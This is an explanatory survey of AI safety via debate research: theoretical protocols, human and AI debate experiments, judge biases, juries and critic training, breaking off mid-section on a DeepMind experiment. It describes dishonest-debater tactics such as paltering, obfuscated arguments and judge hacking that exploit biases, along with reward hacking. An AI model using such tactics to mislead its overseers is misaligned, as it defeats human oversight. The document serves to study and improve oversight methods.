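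The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. For a range up to a 200-digit number, the prime debate would last about 665 rounds. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would need around 10¹⁰⁰ steps to find it. The theorem also assumes the judge is always right about the final step. Irving and colleagues therefore call these results analogies, and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

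### Debating with six pixels

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Given six random pixels from the pen strokes, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player named the right digit and a liar named a wrong one. The players then took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

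The players couldn't lie about a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. The experiment therefore tested paltering, the tactic that persisted under the accuracy rule in the conspiracy experiments. Debate prevented most but not all of this deception. When the liar succeeded, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because players could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

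The honest player's share of wins in the six-pixel game fell to 74.4% when the liar no longer had to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong guess by the judge. The researchers decided which player would be honest, and both players were search programs with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore suggests that honesty was the better strategy in this game, but not that the players would have learned it through training.

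### How human debaters cheated

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the OpenAI team's experiments with human debaters and judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics problem, and the other defended a wrong one. A typical problem was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Crowdworkers often judged carelessly, so the team selected judges who passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

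The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Early debates, in which debaters could write whatever they liked, missed this target even when able judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters used several tactics, and the team devised a rule against each.

| Tactic | How it works | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Avoid precise answers and steer the debate away from weak points | Debaters list separate claims and objections. Each new round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner. |
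| Misleading implication | Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer, and not only the claims themselves. |
| Ambiguity | Use a word in whichever sense suits the moment | The opponent may question a saved copy of the debater from the time of the statement. |
| Overconfidence | Claim near-certainty for something merely likely | Debaters state probabilities, and a formula scores their accuracy. |
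| Looping | Keep returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing the topic of the next round costs a small part of the debater's score. |

A dishonest debater can exploit an ambiguous word, for example by claiming that there are five primes up to 10, three of them "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the lower range, and lists 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the upper one. There are only four, because this counts 5 twice. A copy of the debater saved before the dispute has no information about which range the opponent will choose, so it has to commit to one meaning of "between". If its answer differs from the debater's, the opponent can show the judge both. People can't be copied, so one suggestion for human debaters was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

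The rule against overconfidence uses the average score instead of the number of wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who says 99.99% looks better than one who says 98% whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. But if each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, the honest debater averages −0.10 and the overconfident one −0.18, because the overconfident debater loses more on the rare miss than they gain the rest of the time.

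### How the judge should decide

Having the judge vote for whichever answer they believe after the debate may be a poor way to train debaters. Suppose the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the debaters disagree about the sum of a long list. A helpful debater would state the sum of each half, so that the opponent could dispute one of those sums and narrow the disagreement.

Early in training, both debaters make many mistakes, so an honest judge has no reason to believe what they say about the halves and gives them no credit for saying it. Late in training, if one debater answers first, that answer is nearly always right, so an honest judge will believe it and dismiss the opponent's objections as probable lies. Even catching the first debater in a mistake may not change the judge's mind about the total. An honest judge therefore doesn't reliably reward debaters at either stage for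 explaining their answers or checking each other's.

The OpenAI team's rules instead told judges to set aside their opinion of the main question. If the debaters disagreed about a smaller claim, whoever was right about that claim won the debate. If nobody disputed a claim, the judge assumed the debater who made it could have defended it. The team hoped that debaters would learn to defend simple claims in short debates, and that judges could then rely on such claims in longer ones. For yes-or-no questions, a developer can also assign the sides at random, so that the judge can't infer who is right from the order of speaking.

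These rules encourage debaters to make claims that can be checked, but they treat an argument as sound whenever the opponent fails to find its flaw. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making arguments whose flaws are hard to find.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano call the problem "obfuscated arguments" and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its creators made by multiplying two large primes. Nobody has publicly identified those primes. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater applies a standard test, which shows that such factors exist without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

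1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to dispute. Anyone who could reliably pick a false claim in every round could narrow the range until they found a factor, and nobody knows how to find one for a number this large. If the honest debater guesses, the debate will almost certainly end on a range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's final claim will be true. The halving that exposed Alice's extra prime doesn't work here, because in that example Bob knew which half was false.

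Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for this trick that doesn't require a special number. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a relevant statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then claims both that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. Exactly one claim is wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new 50-50 statement. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument consists of 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checked ten at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

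The judge would see almost the same thing if the complicated argument were honest. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake but can't say where. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and will almost always be correct if it is dishonest.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the researchers had written out less than half of the steps and already had about 30 in each. Some disagreements about individual steps came down to whether a claim was 96% or almost 100% certain. Few human judges could reliably tell these apart, but the difference matters a great deal when every step has to hold. If 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be right, there is only a 29% chance that they all are, compared with 97% if each is 99.9% likely to be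 right.

In the RSA example, the honest debater might explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. They are more worried about experts who know from long experience that an argument is wrong but can't give reasons a layperson could check. A physicist may feel that an approach will go wrong without being able to say at which step. An AI model's knowledge may often be like this, because the model learns patterns from large amounts of data.

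They conclude that debaters may be able to establish an argument only if it is short enough that random checking would find any flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither.

The evidence for this comes from a small set of physics questions. As far as the team could tell, it could construct obfuscated arguments for all of them, but it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. It is also unclear how often AI debaters would discover the tactic, but skilled human debaters did, and training would reward any AI debater that did the same.

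### Making the arguer find the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change which debater has to locate the mistake. Each round works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims to examine next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

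Alice earns points if she correctly identifies the direction of an error in Bob's estimates and loses points if she gets it wrong. Each of Bob's estimates is checked against the ones he gives in the following round, except in the last round, when his estimate is checked against a human judgment.

In the RSA debate, Bob no longer has to say which of Alice's claims is false. In the simplest case, where exactly one of two claims is false, he can give each a 50% chance of being true and a 0% chance that both are. To earn points, Alice would have to show that one of the 50% estimates is too high or that one is too low. She would need to know where a factor is to do that, and neither of them knows. An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns her almost no points.

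Bob can unfortunately use the same tactic against an honest argument. If Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, he can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice can then show only that his estimate for some step was 0.1 points too low. The protocol needs honest arguments that don't collapse because of a small doubt about each part, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if the following always holds:

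if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. ρ is therefore 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For a proof in which all 1,000 steps must hold, ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% doubt about each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

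Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. The first is that if Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every smaller claim, she can guarantee a certain average reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. The available points increase each round, and Bob has to match the truth by the last one. When he does, Alice earns more points than she has lost in all the earlier rounds. The second result is that whatever strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that keeps her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her answers are right. Honest answers are therefore her best policy when stable arguments exist, but without them the protocol rejects even true claims.

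An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the researchers have since corrected. The theorem also requires Bob to do more computation than Alice. The limit on this extra computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into very few pieces at a time.

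Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the protocol, but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. Judges could always protect themselves by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that look the same, and this protocol accepts only stable ones. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. He and Brown-Cohen show that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports a claim. It is still unknown how often such evidence is available and whether a judge can tell that it is independent.

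Prover-estimator debate has had little success in practice so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY, the reading task that Wen and colleagues used. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a gap between what a theory rewards and what models learn in training, and argue that small scale isn't the only cause. But they started from a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a stronger model might do better. Other forms of debate have produced better training results, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports for mathematics.

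### Checking a random part of the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again breaks her claim into smaller ones, but she also states the answer to each. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one of the smaller claims at random for the next round. A human judges the final claim.

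Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support her claim, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one, even if he doesn't know which ones are false. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single false example would overturn her majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

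The one-in-four chance comes from the same stability number, ρ = 4. If the debate has d rounds of splitting, a false answer has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of losing. With three rounds that is 1 in 64, so repeating the debate about 300 times would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking every final claim would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

This protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate, and they hold for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every time, and Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on hers. This should make training easier, because neither debater has to adapt to the other's strategy.

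Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better if it uses the judge only by asking questions and reading the answers. For an argument in which every step must hold, ρ equals the number of smaller claims in each round, and the savings disappear. Long chains of delicate reasoning, like many of those in the physics debates, will therefore still take a lot of work to check unless researchers find another way to use human judgment.

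### What the judge must still get right

Both protocols assume that the judge is right about whatever claim remains at the end, and even small error rates could matter a great deal. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one debate in 300 repetitions about 95% of the time. A developer could allow for a few losses, but a lying Alice is guaranteed to lose only 1.6% of her debates, so telling her apart from an honest one would take many more repetitions.

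Systematic errors would be worse than random ones because repetition doesn't average them out. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what would happen if judges always found claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could word her smaller claims so that the judge's answers contradicted one another. Bob would then lose points whether he predicted the truth or the judge's mistakes. Irving called biased judgment "a big issue" and suggested looking for protocols that can withstand some kinds of systematic error.

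The protocols also need evenly matched debaters. In the same discussion, Irving wrote that if Alice is a stronger model than Bob, or a very different one, she may find arguments that he can't defend against. Using copies of one model and letting each see the other's reasoning should help.

A more basic worry is that some ideas may be too hard for any human judge to understand, however the debaters break them down. Someone from 1800 would find it hard to judge whether a time traveler had really played an online video game, which depends on electricity, computers and the internet. One answer is that the judge only has to decide which debater is more believable at the point where they disagree, even without understanding these things, and that a liar has to keep defending ever narrower claims. A researcher who had raised this objection withdrew most of it after hearing the answer, but still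 thought that debate could fail in practice on questions that would take generations to explain.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the same answer with mathematics. A judge who has never heard of functors or adjoints can still follow this argument: this object is the left adjoint of that one, there is only one object of that kind, and nothing has more than one left adjoint, so this object is unique. But they expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and note that much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can handle so mechanically. The answer also assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in the lie, which an obfuscated argument is designed to prevent.

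Irving and colleagues predicted that debate would work only if the judge was good enough to begin with, and recent experiments with AI judges support this prediction. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for one answer. On coding, logic and mathematics problems, debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

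## Debates before biased judges

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's biases, a practice researchers call judge hacking. Whether debate works in practice therefore depends on how biased the judges are and how much of the resulting damage an opponent can undo.

### When more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

In 2022, researchers tried debate on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used, and found that one or two rounds between human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that debate helped judges when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 took their place. In that study, inattention caused more of the judges' mistakes than rhetoric and style did.

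Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could read and the judges could not. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per debater in each round. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the text exactly. In consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. It had 300 words per round, so judges read about as much as they did in a debate.

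| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This selection used no information about which answer was correct. Yet AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When the researchers applied the same selection method to consultants, the judges became less accurate.

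The debate result is evidence against the argument, because searching harder for statements that would win approval helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. This is probably because the stories contained better quotations for the correct answer, so the search tended to find real evidence. The consultancy result, which used the same stories, is what the argument predicts. Convincing falsehoods may therefore be easier to find than convincing truths only when no opponent responds to them.

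The search was mild, since picking the best of 16 versions shifts a model's output by at most about 1.8 nats per argument. The debaters' earlier training also favored honesty, which may have handicapped them when they defended wrong answers. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotations.

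Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had read an article that the judge could not see. Even then, judges did better when they read the article themselves. On the other tasks, debate helped a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it.

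More capable debaters raised the judges' accuracy only slightly. Picking the most persuasive of four versions of an argument seemed to make debaters more convincing but did not significantly change accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. Khan's result may therefore depend largely on the text being hidden from the judge. Opposing debaters who quote a document can give a judge missing facts more easily than they can give a judge the skill to follow a proof.

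Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI argued for the answer it thought correct, as it would in ordinary use. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed far more often in debate than in consultancy, although they accepted right answers somewhat less often. This trade-off may be worthwhile in training, where every wrong answer a judge accepts earns a reward. But debate doesn't eliminate the problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky and colleagues report that accepting a wrong answer accounted for at least 70% of AI judges' errors in 14 of the 20 setups they reviewed.

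### Rewriting one side to exploit a bias

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater gains by exploiting a particular bias, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers, working at Brown University, rewrote one side of a debate and left the other unchanged.

They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom the story's readers had found most suspicious. Both sides described the scene, argued their case and gave a rebuttal. They could interpret the evidence differently but not invent any. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

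- **Anchoring:** giving too much weight to the first thing one hears.
- **Verbosity:** taking a longer answer for a better one.
- **Jargon:** taking technical or legal language as a sign of expertise.
- **Overlooked fallacies:** failing to notice faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.

Each combination of story and bias had four versions of the debate, two favoring the true accusation and two favoring the false one. With the four original debates, there were 68 debates in total. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for correctly naming the culprit.

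On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% with the manipulation. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant. The verbosity estimate is hard to interpret because the longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, and people may have been responding to that rather than to the length.

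The researchers screened the rewritten debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict towards the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from manipulations that had already changed at least one AI model's verdict, and unscreened ones might have a smaller effect on average. But training also reinforces whatever persuades the judge, so the screening makes the experiment more like training, though with far less optimization pressure.

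A more serious limitation is that the experiment left the other side's speeches unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon in plain words. The experiment therefore measures how susceptible judges are without such replies, but not how much a good reply would reduce the effect. In training, both debaters would also learn the same tricks. If the tricks worked equally well for both, they would not favor falsehood on average, but verdicts would depend less on the evidence.

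Some evidence suggests that a reply would help. When asked after the verdict, about 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. These participants had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, people who had just voted against a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

Participants named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each of the four stories, two with each order, so the difference may partly reflect which mysteries were easier. The two figures average 52%, so the side accusing the culprit had almost no advantage in these debates. Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those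 who gave only other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges' attention to physical evidence might help, but nobody has yet tested this in this setting.

### Judges who start with a wrong belief

Evaluators often have opinions about a subject before a debate begins. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct these opinions. Its experiments involved 507 people and ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

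Participants chose between a true and a false statement on a narrower question, such as American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people instead consulted a single AI that argued for one of the statements. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but they became more confident.

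This is encouraging, but the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce, so part of its gain could come from people guessing again. With roughly 100 people or fewer in each group, the difference of about nine points between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Even after the debate, more than four in ten people chose the false statement.

Confident judges were more often right. Among everyone who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, as Khan's results also suggest. Dropping human verdicts with less than 75% confidence in that experiment kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. But this method would keep the verdicts of judges who had been tricked into confidence in a falsehood, and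 Wen and colleagues found that training can produce this kind of confidence.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing facts, and these models had probably seen most of the facts in training.

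The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the subject. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to compare with human prejudice, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. Some models may just have followed one instruction more than the other.

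### Judges who already know the AI's answer

The people in these debates did not know which answer the AI would have given. An evaluator checking a model's output knows its answer, and usually also knows that the model tends to be right. This knowledge can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 hard questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation from the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written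 to help people evaluate its answer.

Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people who ignored the research and accepted every answer would have done at least as well.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for correct answers. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, which is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look for a contradiction. GPT-4's lists of suggestions did little to help. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

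These findings also cast doubt on a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which reported that people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the conversations about MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that people who questioned the model more tended to do worse. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. They were most accurate when they hadn't asked the model anything.

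Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the questioning may have done no harm. But the pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and trusting the model when you don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test, and that the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Alone, the person guesses the rest and scores 55%. With this strategy, the person scores 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 82% without ever detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning. If a better model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy scores no higher than the model alone.

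The strategy can't explain Bowman and colleagues' results on QuALITY, where participants had no time to read the whole story. The reanalysis found no link between questioning and accuracy there.

Debate has not yet been shown to help human judges do better than they would by reading a leading model's own preferred answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method had done this. Khan's and Carro's experiments compared debate with consultants who argued for wrong answers about half the time, which makes trusting them a bad policy and debate look good by comparison. In a preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues, people who talked with GPT-3.5 and also read one argument for each side scored 73%, while the model alone scored 75%. However, a single exchange of arguments is a weak form of debate, and their main experiment did not test debate.

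### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

Hilton and Irving (2025), of UK AISI, make a theoretical proposal for a form of debate intended to be safe even when judges are biased. They assume that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In their version of debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Where the debate calls for human judgments, Bob may replace the human's answers with his own on up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

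Suppose the human might be asked any of 1,000 questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule ten answers. Alice claims that a suspect was at a railway station at noon. Forty of the questions each ask whether a different witness really saw the suspect there, and Alice needs the human to believe more than 20 of the witnesses.

| Alice's claim | Witnesses the human believes | After Bob overrules ten answers | Winner |
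|---|---|---|---|
| True, with strong support | 36 | 26 | Alice |
| True, with weaker support | 28 | 18 | Bob |
| False, but the human wrongly believes 9 witnesses | 25 | 15 | Bob |

A false claim that depends on ten or fewer human errors always loses, because Bob can overrule the mistaken answers. But some true claims lose too. If Alice's whole case rested on one train ticket, Bob could defeat it by overruling a single answer. As in prover-estimator debate, an argument can win only if small doubts don't overturn it.

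The unsolved problem is which questions the fraction should refer to. Hilton and Irving distinguish the questions people normally receive from the questions that trained debaters would lead them to, and the two sets could be very different. Suppose that one ordinary question in 200 is about handwriting and that people get half of these wrong. This adds only 0.25 percentage points to their overall error rate. But if a dishonest Alice learns to make every dispute depend on handwriting, the human will be wrong half the time. If Bob could correct only 1% of the answers in those debates, that would be far too few.

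If the limit refers to ordinary questions instead, Bob can overrule every answer about handwriting, since these make up only 0.5% of the total. The dishonest Alice loses, but so does an honest Alice whose case depends on handwriting. A commenter on the proposal made the more general point that, with enough possible questions, only a tiny fraction are relevant to any one claim. With 100,000 questions in the railway example, Bob could overrule 1,000, including all 40 about the witnesses, so no evidence from them could save Alice.

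Choosing ε is also difficult because many important questions have no answer key to show how often people are wrong. One suggestion in the discussion is to have teams of experts spend longer on some questions and compare their answers. Another is to raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work at hand and then lower it a little. That method would set ε by what keeps debate useful, and people's actual error rate might be higher.

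The experiments suggest that the assumption is demanding. Judges were wrong about half the time in the detective debates and more than 40% of the time in Carro's. Those judges decided whole disputes, whereas the human in Hilton and Irving's proposal would answer small questions after a long process had narrowed the dispute. The proposal needs that process to produce questions that people almost always answer correctly.

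### Juries

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows if judges decide independently and each is right more than half the time. With 101 such judges who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time.

Majority voting reduces random errors but, by the same arithmetic, amplifies a bias that the judges share. If a manipulation lowers the accuracy of each of the 101 judges by 8.6 points (the average shift in the detective debates) to 46.4%, the majority is right only 23% of the time.

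Adding judges also helps less when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, then averaging n judges reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent judges, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes roughly this situation in a panel of AI judges, where the best single judge did better than the panel. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than its best member, because the top models mostly made the same mistakes. Letting the models debate the verdict made them less accurate.

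People's biases vary more from person to person, so a human jury might do better. Carro and colleagues cite an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that diverse juries might reduce the risk of judge hacking. They tested this by combining their participants' individual answers into votes. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3% of the time, the best results of any method they tried with people. But individual participants averaged 61.3% after reading the debates, so majority voting added only about one percentage point and weighted voting about four. When groups of people discussed the question for several minutes, their accuracy stayed at about 63%.

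Discussion was riskier among AI judges. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. With three judges, a judge in the minority switched 26% of the time when right and 18% of the time when wrong. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Panels of different models did better. With seven judges, members of a wrong minority corrected themselves 28% of the time, while members of a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 11% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Diversity may not be the only cause, because these panels were already more accurate before the debate and the researchers had given their members different personal backgrounds to imitate. Voting would avoid the pressure to conform, but the researchers did not test it in diverse panels.

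UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists pooled judgments, confidence weighting and discussion among its open questions about human supervision. Another is whether giving evaluators more time would improve training enough to make up for the smaller number of ratings. Using a jury also reduces the number of ratings, since seven people who judge one debate together could have judged seven debates separately.

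## Training a model against a critic

Most debate experiments measure how often judges decide correctly, but don't train the debaters on the verdicts. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which does train on them. It compares a model trained only on an AI judge's approval with one trained against a critic that tries to talk the judge out of approving. The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers, so they could see whether the model was getting better at mathematics or only at winning approval.

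### Earlier critics

OpenAI had trained models to help human evaluators by criticizing summaries, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that their writers had included deliberately. Reviewers who saw eight of the model's criticisms found this flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for reviewers without help. The help didn't make reviewers noticeably less careful, since the summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for the other reviewers.

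The models could sometimes detect that a summary was flawed but not explain why, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. A critic can warn an evaluator only about flaws the critic can describe.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looked for errors in computer code. Contractors put subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of those programs. Knowing about one real bug in each program helped the raters agree on which critiques were good. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review.

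But CriticGPT raised trivial complaints and reported imaginary bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but reported more false ones, so a developer has to trade thoroughness against reliability. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors alone and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would lead to better models but did not test this. They warned that critics might introduce new biases into the ratings.

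*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters themselves. They debated reading comprehension questions with two possible answers and had to defend the wrong one half the time. The experiment could therefore show that training helped judges choose the right answer, but not that it made a model's own answers more accurate.

### How the DeepMind experiment worked

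In the DeepMind experiment, the model chose its own answers. Each round went as follows:

1. A solver wrote a solution to a problem, ending in a final answer.
2. A critic read the solution and wrote a short objection.
3. A judge read both and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times independently.
4. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remainder. If six of the eight votes accepted the answer, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

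One model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic and learned from both rewards. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The solver started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

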